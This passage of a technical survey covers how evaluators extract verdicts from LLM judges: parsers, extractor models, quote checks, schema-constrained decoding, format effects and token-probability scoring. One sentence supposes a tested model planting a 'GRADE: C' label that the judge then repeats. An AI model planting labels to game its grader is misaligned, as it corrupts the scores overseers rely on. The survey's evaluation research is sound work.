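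The mapping may have introduced its own errors. Garware and Zisad acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tolerant parser accepts a wrong label. Their results by category are also oddly all-or-nothing, with ten categories at 100% and three (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing) at 0%. They suggest, plausibly, that the model confuses these three because the attacks leave similar traces in a log, but a fault in the category mapping could produce the same pattern.

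Until someone has checked the extraction, readers should treat a published accuracy figure as a lower bound only if the parser's errors all lower the score. A parser that records "I cannot call this solution correct" as a pass raises the score.

The case is also weaker evidence against strict rules than it appears from the headline numbers. The parser failed to find the threat type all 50 times, so a count of missing labels would have revealed the problem immediately, but the program hid it by scoring each missing label as a wrong answer. Accepting a space, a hyphen or an underscore in a field name means tolerating differences in layout, and *PRIMEAPE* shows that a parser can do this without having to interpret meaning.

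### Versions, tests and re-scoring

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that a parser is software, and developers already know how to find and fix software faults. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a system in which three pairs of models answer a question separately and then vote. The system's parser reads answers instead of verdicts. It removes any hidden reasoning, looks first for an explicit final-answer marker near the end, and then tries weaker patterns. If none matches, it reports an invalid answer.

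Unit tests run the parser on awkward strings. Some check that it finds an answer in an unusual form, and others check that it doesn't mistake other text for an answer, such as a "yes" or "no" in the middle of an explanation. The second type guards against the misreadings that a tolerant rule makes more likely. A test suite for *SLMJury*'s parser could include "I cannot call this solution correct" and fail if the parser returned "Correct".

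Every results file records the parser version that produced it. Before the vote, the program compares the versions recorded for the three pairs and stops if they differ. Without this check, one pair could lose a vote because its answer was parsed with an older rule.

During development, Ren and colleagues found that their rule for yes-or-no questions was too narrow and missed answers like "A: Yes". They corrected the parser that all the compared methods shared and re-scored every stored output that the change affected. Applying the correction to every method was important because their system beat a single pair of models by 1.81 percentage points on average, and correcting only one side could have created or erased a gap of that size.

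After the fix, the parser found an answer in 99.93% of cases on average and in at least 99.76% for every combination of model and dataset. These figures don't measure how often it misread the answer.

Repairing a parser after seeing the scores can bias the results, because an evaluator is more likely to look for bugs when a favoured model does badly than when it does well. Re-scoring every output with the same new rule reduces this bias, but the evaluator still chose which failures to investigate. It is safer to settle the rules on a separate sample of outputs before computing any scores, and to publish both the old and new scores if the rules change later.

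Tests also cover only the wordings that someone has thought of, and the next judge may write differently. Before using a new judge, an evaluator can run the parser on a sample of the judge's outputs, then read all those where it found no verdict and some of those that only a low-confidence rule could match. If many of the unparsed outputs state a clear verdict in ordinary prose, better layout rules won't recover them. The evaluator then has to change the prompt, accept the missing verdicts or use a reader that understands sentences.

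## The case for a second model that reads the verdict

A judge can state the same conclusion in many ways. "The date is ten years early", "I'd pass this without hesitation" and "Full marks, despite the odd phrasing" are all clear verdicts, but none contains the word "correct" or "incorrect". An extractor model can use the meaning of the sentence, so it can recover verdicts that a parser discards.

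Asking for a fixed format doesn't make the problem go away. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, had 36 open-weight models answer questions from 15 benchmarks and told each one to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. On maths questions, Llama-3 70B broke the format more than 60% of the time. Marking by parser put its accuracy 30.4 percentage points too low, and 29.0 of those points were due to answers that the parser couldn't find. The 8B version of the same model lost only 5.4 points, so an evaluator can't count on larger models to follow the format better. (The reference labels came from another model, but human annotators agreed with them 97.5% of the time.)

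Better reading wouldn't recover every loss of this kind. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a text passage, but none of that loss came from parse failures. The parser found the answers, and the scoring rule then rejected many of them, often because they were wordier than the answer key. A judge's verdict comes from a short list of labels and doesn't have to be matched against a key in this way, so only the losses from parse failures are relevant to judges. Most of the evidence on extractor models should be treated with the same caution, because it comes from reading tested models' answers rather than judges' verdicts.

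### xFinder and the extraction task

Trained extractors began with *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which was motivated by evaluation frameworks reporting different scores for the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2%, depending on which of three frameworks' regular expressions extracted its answers. It scored 80.2% when xFinder extracted them. The extractor did no better than regular expressions that suited the model's answers, but it removed the risk of choosing unsuitable ones.

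xFinder receives the question, the response, the type of answer and the allowed options. It does not receive the reference answer. Its task is to find the sentence that states the final answer and return the matching option. The definition allows for three kinds of sentence:

- the bare answer, such as "B"
- the answer in a stock phrase, such as "The final answer is B"
- the question turned into a statement, such as "Mark will be 24 years old in 10 years"

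If several sentences qualify, xFinder should take the one that follows the reasoning. If none qualifies, or several do and there is no reasoning to set one apart, it should output "[No valid answer]".

The 26,900 training examples came from ten models' responses to eight tasks. GPT-4 labelled each example twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled all the maths examples and any others where the two labels differed. The researchers also changed the list of options in half of the lettered questions and reworded some of the stock phrases to stop xFinder from memorising one layout. They then fine-tuned 19 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

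The harder of their two tests used 4,482 responses to 11 tasks that were not in the training data, all labelled by hand.

| Reader | Answers extracted correctly |
|---|---|
| UltraEval's rules | 39.78% |
| EleutherAI's harness | 67.80% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 69.57% |
| OpenCompass's rules | 74.38% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.42% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.18% |

The figures for UltraEval and OpenCompass cover only lettered and maths questions, because their rules don't handle the other types. The test was also difficult for rule-based extraction in general, because its prompts didn't ask for a fixed closing phrase. Asking for one closed part of the gap on the other test set, where EleutherAI's harness reached 81.13% and the smallest xFinder reached 96.88%.

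GPT-4 did worse than the best set of rules, which is odd because it had supplied most of the labels that xFinder learned from. A plausible explanation is that the task has conventions, such as returning no answer when two candidates conflict, that are easier to learn from thousands of examples than from a prompt. If so, part of xFinder's lead comes from having learned the annotators' conventions, and the lead would be smaller for an evaluator who uses different ones.

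Errors in extracting an answer often leave the score unchanged. OpenCompass extracted 74.38% of answers correctly but graded 88.70% of responses correctly, because a wrong answer usually still counts as wrong when the parser misses it or mistakes it for another wrong answer. Mistaking one binary verdict for another does change the response's score, because the only other label is the opposite one.

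The small models are also cheap to run. Extracting answers from 800 responses cost $5.06 with GPT-4 and about $0.02 with the smallest xFinder.

### Verifiers that see the reference answer

Several of the same researchers then changed the task in *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They trained models that receive the question, the full response and the reference answer, and return "correct" or "incorrect". Such a model, called a verifier, is a judge, not an extractor. *VerifyBench* (2025) defines verifiers to also include pipelines that first extract the answer in a separate step. xVerify extracts and judges in one call, so its label doesn't show whether an error came from reading the response or from judging the answer.

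Every version of xVerify matched the human-checked labels more than 95% of the time, and no rule-based framework reached 80%. GPT-4o, with only a prompt, scored about 96%.

These numbers depend heavily on the test. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which several models gave the same verdict. After human labelling and further filtering, 2,817 hard cases remained. An 8-billion-parameter xVerify got 80.8% of them right, GPT-4o got 76.4%, and the paper's own largest verifier got 90.8%, though it had the advantage of training data from the same collection. A reader that is 95% accurate on ordinary responses may still do badly on the ones a parser can't handle, which are the ones an evaluator most wants it for.

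Most of the responses the models disagreed about were wrong, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that model judges lean towards accepting wrong answers. They also added a third label, "invalid", for flawed questions and for responses that were cut off, got stuck in a loop or refused to answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising these than at telling right answers from wrong ones. An extractor with the same weakness would tend to return a verdict even when the judge's text stops before giving one.

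A verifier's output can also fail to parse. When the researchers replaced xVerify's usual prompt with one from another benchmark, it stopped following the instructions and they could not report a score for it. The reader in *BERT-as-a-Judge* avoids this risk because it is a small classifier that returns a probability instead of text that must be parsed.

Later work has brought rules back in. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) gives its verifier tools for calculations and unit conversions. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, put code in front of a general model, GPT-5.4-Mini. Each piece of code may return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and the model sees only the cases on which all the code abstains. They accepted a piece of code only if it caused no errors on 5,000 practice examples. Their comparison averages accuracy over four benchmarks:

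| Verifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 57.38% |
| Math-Verify, a rule library for maths | 65.80% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 84.00% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 89.37% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts | 91.03% |
| CoSineVerifier with tools (three benchmarks only) | 92.73% |
| AutoVerifier | 93.05% |

A small commercial model with no special training now beats the specialist verifiers of mid-2025, so the main reason to train a specialist is cost. Adding the code improved accuracy by 1.76 points over the same model with only the prompt, and cut model calls by 32%. These results are about judging, but the same arrangement would also suit reading verdicts, with strict rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

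### How MedVision keeps the extractor from judging

MedVision tests how well models measure tumours and other lesions, angles and distances in medical images, and how well they locate structures. Its published scores come from a parser that accepts an answer only between a pair of answer tags, so a model that measures well but puts its numbers in bold type instead of in the tags is scored as a miss. To count these misses, the developers added Gemma 4 31B as an extractor, under strict limits.

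The extractor is not given the image or the true measurement, and it is never asked whether a value is right. It has to quote the sentence where it found the answer. A program then searches the original response for that quote and takes the digits from the matching text, ignoring any number the extractor gives. If the response contains "407.02 by 325.62" and the extractor miscopies the first number as 470.02, the program still stores 407.02.

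Every response ends up with one of four outcomes:

- **Answer in expected format:** the parser had already found it.
- **Answer in another format:** the extractor found it and the program located the quote.
- **No answer stated:** the tested model declined to answer or stopped early.
- **Undetermined:** the parser failed and the extractor's output was unusable.

The last two both leave a blank, but the tested model causes one and the pipeline causes the other. About 0.4% of all responses are undetermined. Some of these may also contain answers, so the developers call the improvement from re-reading a minimum.

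| Task | Responses | Rejected by the parser | Readable before | Readable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 23.0% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle and distance | 37,080 | 26.2% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision uses "success" in the last two columns to mean the share of responses with a readable answer, not accuracy. A response that gets a tumour's size wrong by a factor of ten still counts as a success if the program can read the number. The share for Llama-3.2-11B on tumours and lesions rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, which shows that nearly all of its apparent failures were formatting errors but doesn't show how well it measures.

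The extractor recovered between 55% and 76% of the rejected responses, depending on the task. The rejections were very uneven across models. On angles and distances, the strict parser rejected 90.8% of the responses from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A ranking based on that parser would partly reflect how the models format their answers.

If the parser has found an answer, that answer stands, whatever the extractor returns. This protects the published numbers, and it works well here because a parser that needs answer tags seldom misreads anything. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the opposite order for multiple-choice questions, so a letter from GPT-4o-mini replaces the parser's. That parser is much looser. As a last resort, it collects every letter that comes after the word "answer" or "correct", in upper or lower case, and keeps the last one. Taken literally,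 this rule reads "Option C is correct because it is prime" as B, from the first letter of "because". A parser should therefore overrule the extractor only if its rule is strict.

MedVision's developers warn that the extractor's output differs from run to run, even on identical hardware and with the model always choosing the most probable token. Tiny numerical differences in the software that runs the model cause this variation. They advise researchers to publish the saved outputs rather than rely on a rerun to reproduce them. Their pipeline also labels each output with a fingerprint of the prompt and does not combine outputs from different prompts. Anyone can recompute the score from the saved outputs, but finding out how much it would change in a second run requires running the extractor again.

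### An audit of an extractor

*LogicSkills* is a formal logic benchmark whose answers include formulas and small counterexamples. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the answers, then used the same model to compare 100 extractions with the original responses. GPT-4o flagged five as possibly unfaithful, and a person reviewed those five and ten of the others.

One of the five was a clear error. The tested model had revised part of its answer midway, and the extractor kept the old version. In another, the extractor copied a malformed formula correctly but didn't repair it. The remaining three responses contradicted themselves, and the reviewer considered the extractions reasonable. This gives the reported faithfulness rate of 98% to 99%.

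The audit is useful but weaker than the figure suggests. The same model extracted the verdicts and flagged the errors, so it may have failed to flag the kinds of mistakes it makes, and no person saw 85 of the 100 cases. A person checked 10 of the 95 unflagged cases and found no errors, but that is statistically compatible with errors in as many as 23 of the 95. The true number is probably far lower, but the audit can't show whether the extractor is 99% or 93% faithful. Having a person read 100 randomly chosen cases would have taken a few hours and given a firmer answer.

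*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on the language model of that name, compared a parser and a model judge with human annotators' marks on 1,200 answers, then relied on the model judge.

### What a located quote proves

A quote is only useful if a program checks that it exists. In *WorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds made of blocks, and a checking model must quote the lines that build each feature. Before the developers added a search for the quotes, the checking model gave credit for a palm tree by quoting a plausible line of code that appeared nowhere in the file. The search ignores spacing and tolerates some copying errors. If a quote still doesn't match, the checking model may choose line numbers instead, and the program rebuilds the quote from those lines so that the model doesn't write the text itself.

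A genuine quote can still fail the search. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) had a model collect facts about plants and animals, and found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotes word for word in the source text. Many of the rest came from fields that the program didn't search, or failed to match because of added formatting characters. The researchers also note that a matching quote may not support the recorded value.

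This limitation matters for all three main objections to extractor models. The most serious is that the extractor may judge the case again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, hide the reference answer from their extractor because it might copy the value from there instead of finding it in the response. They also hide the image, because a model that saw it might work out an answer the response never gave. In their audits, hiding this material and leaving the final check to a program reduced the number of bad responses that received credit.

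With a judge's verdict, hiding the reference answer isn't enough, because the judge usually repeats it. Suppose a judge of the Suez question writes:

> The response gives 1859, which matches the reference year, 1869. GRADE: C

An extractor can see that the years differ and return "incorrect". If the extractor must quote the verdict and a program reads the label from the quote, the result is C, the label the judge mistakenly gave. Quoting therefore prevents re-judging as long as the quoted words include a label.

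If the judge writes "The date is ten years early", the program can confirm that the sentence is in the verdict, but not that the extractor interpreted it correctly. MedVision avoids this problem because a number's digits are the same whatever the surrounding sentence says. The protection is therefore weakest for verdicts in free prose, which are the main reason to use an extractor. A person can still check the stored quote quickly if it is a whole sentence. A shorter quote can reverse the judge's meaning, as when "correct" is taken from "I can't call this correct".

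The second objection is that the extractor may have to choose between conflicting statements. Requiring a quote does little to prevent errors here, because a superseded statement is still in the text and a search for it will succeed. The search would have succeeded in *LogicSkills*, where GPT-4o missed a mid-response revision. It would also succeed for a "GRADE: C" that the tested model planted and the judge repeated. A rule about which statement counts helps more. *CompassVerifier* counts a wrong answer as correct if the model later corrects it, and a right answer as incorrect if the model later abandons it. An evaluator could apply the same rule to verdicts by having the extractor quote every sentence that states a verdict, so that a program can take the last one or flag the conflict.

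Extractors may also return a verdict that the judge never gave. Requiring a quote prevents verdicts based on no text at all, but an extractor can still quote unfinished reasoning. If the judge's output breaks off after "The first three steps are right", an extractor can quote that sentence and return "correct". If such errors mostly favour one label, they bias the score in that direction.

A program can apply a stricter test by checking what the quote contains. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a model extracts settings from test records, and the program deletes any value that doesn't agree with its quote in numbers, units and keywords. For some settings the quote must also contain particular words, such as wording about aborting for an abort limit. The deletions turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, but they also removed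 some correct ones. The researchers call the results optimistic because they finished the keyword rules after looking at the errors. An evaluator who required a verdict word in every quote would reject "The first three steps are right", but also "The date is ten years early", which would bring back some of the parse failures that the extractor was meant to fix.

Some prompts encourage the extractor to invent a verdict by giving it no way to report that it found none. The prompt in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, tells the extractor to return only the answer, taken from the boxed expression or, if there is none, from the final conclusion. If a solution stops halfway, an extractor that follows this prompt will probably return an intermediate result. The extractor in QSTN, a Python library for putting survey questions to language models, chooses from the survey's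 answer options. Its prompt mentions a label for "no valid answer" only if the user has defined one.

*LogicSkills* uses an extractor that may return "Indeterminate". After Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on two related logic tasks, its accuracy at choosing valid conclusions fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because it chose a conclusion less often. The share of responses that chose any conclusion dropped from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses barely changed (37.7% before and 35.0% after). An extractor that had to pick an answer would have hidden this by recording the missing answers as reasoning errors.

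## The case for constraining the judge's output

A parser or an extractor model has to interpret whatever the judge wrote. An evaluator can avoid this step by restricting the judge's verdict to one of a few permitted labels in a named field. The software that runs the model blocks tokens that would break this format, so the judge can't put the verdict in bold, rename the field or answer "somewhat_similar". The judge chooses the label itself, and a program only has to look it up.

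This argument applies only if software enforces the format, but people also use "structured output" to describe weaker arrangements. One is a request for JSON in the prompt, which the judge may not follow. Biskupski and Kleber tested only this arrangement. JSON mode, a setting that several AI companies offer, guarantees valid JSON but not the right fields or labels. An enforced schema guarantees all three if the judge finishes its output.

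### How software blocks a token

A schema describes the output that the evaluator will accept. For the Suez question, it might require a JSON object with an `explanation` field, which can hold any text, and a `verdict` field, which must hold "correct" or "incorrect". Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that produces every acceptable output and no others. In simplified form:

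```
output → {"explanation": text, "verdict": label}
label  → "correct" or "incorrect"
```

The software keeps track of the judge's position in this grammar and repeats four steps for every token:

1. The judge assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the next token from them.

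Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule as a proportionality. With the division written out, the new probability of a token *t* is:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) · *v*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) · *v*(*u*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the judge's own probability for the token, given the text so far, and *v*(*t*) is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

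In an invented example with only three possible tokens, the judge has just reached the verdict field:

| Next token | Judge's probability | Does the grammar allow it? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| correct | 0.3 | Yes | 0.6 |
| incorrect | 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 |

If "not" was going to become "not correct", the judge had a 70% chance of rejecting the answer. Under the constraint, the output is valid, but the more likely verdict changes from rejection to acceptance, which now has a 60% chance.

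Naming the permitted labels in the prompt makes this much less likely, because the judge puts most of its probability on those labels. Constraining the output is a poor substitute for giving that instruction. Lee and colleagues excluded conditions that enforced a format without describing it in the prompt, because the output was incoherent.

The rule also applies only to the next token. Suppose the permitted labels are "partly correct" and "incorrect", and the judge gives "partly" a probability of 0.6 and "incorrect" 0.4. After "partly", it would write "wrong" nine times out of ten and "correct" once, but the grammar only allows "correct" there, so the output is "partly correct" 60% of the time. Comparing the complete labels would give "partly correct" a weight of 0.06 against 0.4 for "incorrect", or about 13%. Researchers have developed methods that approximate this comparison, since an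 exact calculation is intractable for long outputs. An evaluator can avoid the problem more simply by choosing single-token labels, such as A and B.

### Explanation first, verdict second

The order of the fields matters. If `verdict` comes first, the explanation can only defend a choice that the judge has already made.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at joining the last letters of several words in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. Every JSON-mode response had put the answer before the reason. A schema can prevent this by fixing the order of the fields, which JSON mode doesn't do.

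*DeepStress* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for information, uses a judge schema that puts the reasoning field first. That field's description also contains the judge's instructions, such as not to attempt the problem itself.

A judge that explains first can still be cut off before its verdict, because blocking invalid tokens doesn't stop it from reaching its output limit. A generous limit makes this less likely. A model with a separate reasoning stage can also reason without constraints and apply the schema only to its final output, one of the arrangements Lee and colleagues tested.

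### What a closed list leaves out

A closed list of labels rules out undefined ones, but it also forces the judge to choose when none of them fits. The benchmark question may be faulty, or the tested model's response may stop halfway. A judge that wants to refuse can say so in the explanation field ("I can't assess this material") and must then still fill in "correct" or "incorrect". Without the schema, this would probably have been a parse failure that someone could notice. With it, the program stores an invented verdict in perfectly valid JSON. (Valid JSON can also be empty, as some of the code-comment judges' outputs were, unless the schema requires content.)

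The evaluator can add a label for abstention, but it has to be clear whether the tested model or the judge is abstaining. *DeepStress* lets its judge answer "is_uncertain" if the tested model says that it doesn't know or asks for more information. That label describes the tested model, so a judge that can't reach a verdict still has no suitable option. A list such as "correct", "incorrect", "not attempted" and "cannot judge" separates the two cases, however the evaluator later scores them.

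### From 24% parse failures to almost none

The clearest before-and-after case comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a September 2026 study by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari of Google on how often judges change their verdicts when they see the same case again. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, in both orders, ten times each. The judges wrote in free text and were asked to give a verdict of A, B or tie. About 24% of Gemini's outputs failed to parse, compared with almost none of Haiku's.

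Ayyagari then enforced a schema that required an explanation followed by a verdict, and the failure rate fell to about 0%. The full study used four judges and three benchmarks. At least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every combination of judge and benchmark that ran to completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Arena-Hard had the lowest rate, with 94 of 50,000 verdicts missing.

The 24% failure rate isn't typical of judges, or even of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ayyagari had set that model's reasoning budget to 128 tokens, the lowest it accepts. Explanations for this task normally take a few hundred tokens, but some of Gemini's ran past the limit of 4,096. Ayyagari attributes this to repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until something stops it, and thinks a standard reasoning budget would probably have prevented them.

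The budget stayed at 128 tokens in the full study, so a larger budget can't explain the improvement. How the schema helped is less clear, because a judge can get stuck in a loop inside a JSON text field as easily as in ordinary prose, and the grammar would allow it. Ayyagari suggests that constrained decoding also steers the model away from the loop, which fits the result but is only a guess.

Other judges do well without enforcement. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for JSON but nothing enforced it, and the program still recovered a label from all 72,620 judgments. The prompt probably helped by requesting the label first and a brief explanation last, so a long explanation could not have pushed the label past the output limit. Some of the JSON may have been invalid, because the published total includes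 any labels found by the parser's fallback text search.

So an enforced schema can prevent parse failures in a quarter of a judge's verdicts or in none of them, depending on the judge and its settings. Parse failures still need to be counted when a schema is enforced. Ayyagari's program stopped the study if more than 1% of verdicts in the first round, or 0.5% in any later round, failed to parse. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five judges, credits its enforced schema with eliminating parse failures but still retries each judge call up to three times, presumably because a schema can't prevent a dropped connection.

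### Does a required format make models reason worse?

The main objection to constraints is that they may change the judgment itself. Most of this debate goes back to Tam and colleagues, who tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on reasoning and classification tasks. They used another model to extract the answers so that format errors wouldn't affect the scores. Reasoning generally got worse as the format got stricter. On classification, JSON mode did about as well as looser formats and sometimes better, which they attributed to the shorter list of possible answers.

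Those models are now old, and some of the larger drops are hard to interpret. When the prompt specified the JSON fields, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 87% to 23%, but about 60% of its JSON for those problems also had parsing errors. Late in the study, Tam and colleagues tried an enforced schema, which OpenAI had just introduced, with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
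|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.57% | 86.95% | 91.71% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.85% | 76.43% | 81.77% |
| Joining last letters | 83.11% | 76.00% | 86.07% |

The enforced schema did much better than JSON mode and, averaged over the three tasks, about as well as free text. The remaining differences are small, given that results for the same format often varied by several points between prompts. People cite the paper against constraints, but its results are fairly favorable to the kind that judges now use.

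Later studies tried to find out where the loss comes from. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science and logic questions, with and without a required format. They ran the same prompt with constrained decoding on and off to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. For six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by blocking tokens lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

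Part of the apparent loss from structured output was also a reading error. On the maths questions, the rule-based scoring kept missing correct answers inside the formatting. The measured loss shrank when a model judge replaced the rules.

The three newest of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when prompted to use a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher with enforced JSON than with free text on all three subjects. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with enforced JSON, but its maths score fell by 59 points with enforced XML. An evaluator should therefore test the exact format rather than assume that all constraints are equally safe.

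Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a worse result for one of the same models. On 100 hard maths problems, asking for JSON cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so formatting lowers accuracy only when a task is already near the limit of what the model can do.

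The length of Fan's format helps reconcile the two findings about Haiku. The format required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step, and much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini's loss, however, remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. A judge's schema usually has two or three short fields, so it probably causes a smaller loss than Fan's format, though nobody in these studies measured that directly.

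The way software enforces the format also affects accuracy. In Fan's comparison, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer through a function call (a structured request to another program). When forced to make the call, the model sent only the call's contents, with no reasoning beforehand. Ayyagari also used forced calls for the Claude judges, but included an explanation field where they could reason.

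Other results are mixed. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, whereas Ray (2026) found that strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. Strong models can also lose accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths with JSON, a difference of 7 problems out of 133.

Fan, like Lee and colleagues, recommends letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer. In Fan's tests this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. CRANE, a 2025 method that Fan describes, adds grammar rules that permit reasoning. A free-text explanation field does something similar for a judge. An evaluator can also make two calls, one for an unrestricted judgment and one to convert it into JSON. The model in the second call is then an extractor with constrained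 output, and like any other extractor it can misread the judgment or replace it with its own.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models solving problems. Comparing a response with a reference answer is closer to classification, where constraints did little harm even in 2024. Constraints could do more harm to a judge that has to solve a hard maths problem itself, so for that kind of judge it is worth comparing constrained and free verdicts on a sample before choosing a format.

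### The same judge in two formats

Even if a format doesn't harm reasoning, it can change the judge's verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compares two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rates their similarity 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, the two verdicts don't flatly contradict each other, but an evaluator who counts 3 as a pass would get opposite results from the two formats.

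To find out where the difference arises, the researchers traced the computation inside five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They took prompts that differed only in the material or rating under assessment and measured which internal connections carried the effect of that change to the output, first for ratings and then for labels such as "Yes" and "No". The two sets of connections overlapped in the middle and later layers, then split near the output. In one comparison on Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 components analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels.

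This suggests that the model forms one assessment and then converts it into the requested format, and that the inconsistency comes from the conversion. The researchers tested this by copying the shared part's activity from a prompt with a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the label turned positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. Results elsewhere varied widely. In Gemma-3-27B, the same procedure worked on 96.8% of sentence-similarity pairs but only 0.7% of pairs in a task with three possible labels.

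Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failed transfers to the output paths, which they think become more selective in larger models. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean the assessment itself differs between formats, but other experiments on the same components support their explanation.

Gemma-3-12B is the main exception. In the other four models, switching off the shared part severely damaged the judgments but generally harmed factual knowledge less than switching off a random part of the same size. In Gemma-3-12B, switching off the shared part cut accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 79% to 18%, while switching off the random part cut it to 56%. The boy-and-lake example comes from this model, which fits the explanation least well because it has no cleanly separate judging component. The study also covers no commercial judges, and its models gave a rating or label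 without written reasoning.

Independent work supports the broader claim. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an answer was correct and varied only the required reply format. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). A simple predictor trained on the models' internal activity when they had to reply yes or no worked almost as well when they had to reply A or B.

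The models' verdicts lost much more accuracy when the meaning was reversed, either by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" or by making "No" mean correct. After the researchers removed the directions in the models' internal activity associated with how the model had to reply, the predictor still reached 0.80 on the negated question, against 0.67 for the verdicts themselves. The models apparently still encoded an assessment that their verdicts did not reflect. For an evaluator, the choice between "Yes" and "A" therefore matters little, but a schema field called `is_incorrect` is likely to make verdicts less accurate.

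The choice between a label and a scale also affects how often cases tie. Developers sometimes have a judge score a pool of examples and keep the best ones for training. If the judge marks 60 of 100 examples "yes" and the developer needs only 20, the developer has to choose among the 60 at random. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three judges that always chose the most probable token and found that the format determined the pattern of ties almost regardless of the judge. It recommends publishing the format word for word, along with the decoding rule, the probability of a tie and the share of verdicts that parsed.

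These changes are not misreadings, because the program stores exactly the label that the judge gave. The judge would have given a different label in a different format. Constraining the output removes errors from the reading step, but it makes the wording of the schema part of the measurement.

### Reading the verdict from token probabilities

An evaluator with access to the judge's token probabilities doesn't need a written verdict at all. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models judge their own answers to maths problems. They added up the probability of every token that meant YES at the point where the verdict was due, did the same for NO, and calculated:

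*p*(YES) = YES total / (YES total + NO total)

If the YES tokens have a total probability of 0.54 and the NO tokens 0.36, the score is 0.6, which is YES's share of the combined probability. A written verdict would have been "YES", the same as for a judge that was 99% sure. This matters when an evaluator wants to rank answers, for example to send the most doubtful ones to a person. For Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.873 and the written verdicts 0.582. The same approach works for ratings, where an even split between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5.

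A program still has to decide which tokens mean YES and which mean NO, so the substring bug can come back. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens matched a naive rule for words beginning with "NO", including " not" and " November". But switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by at most about 0.001 in any of six tests, presumably because a judge assigns almost no probability to words like "November" when it is about to give its verdict.

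Commercial services that share token probabilities typically return only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder recalculated their scores with that limit and found almost no change. In the worst case, neither YES nor NO appeared in the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 answers, and they gave those a neutral score of 0.5.

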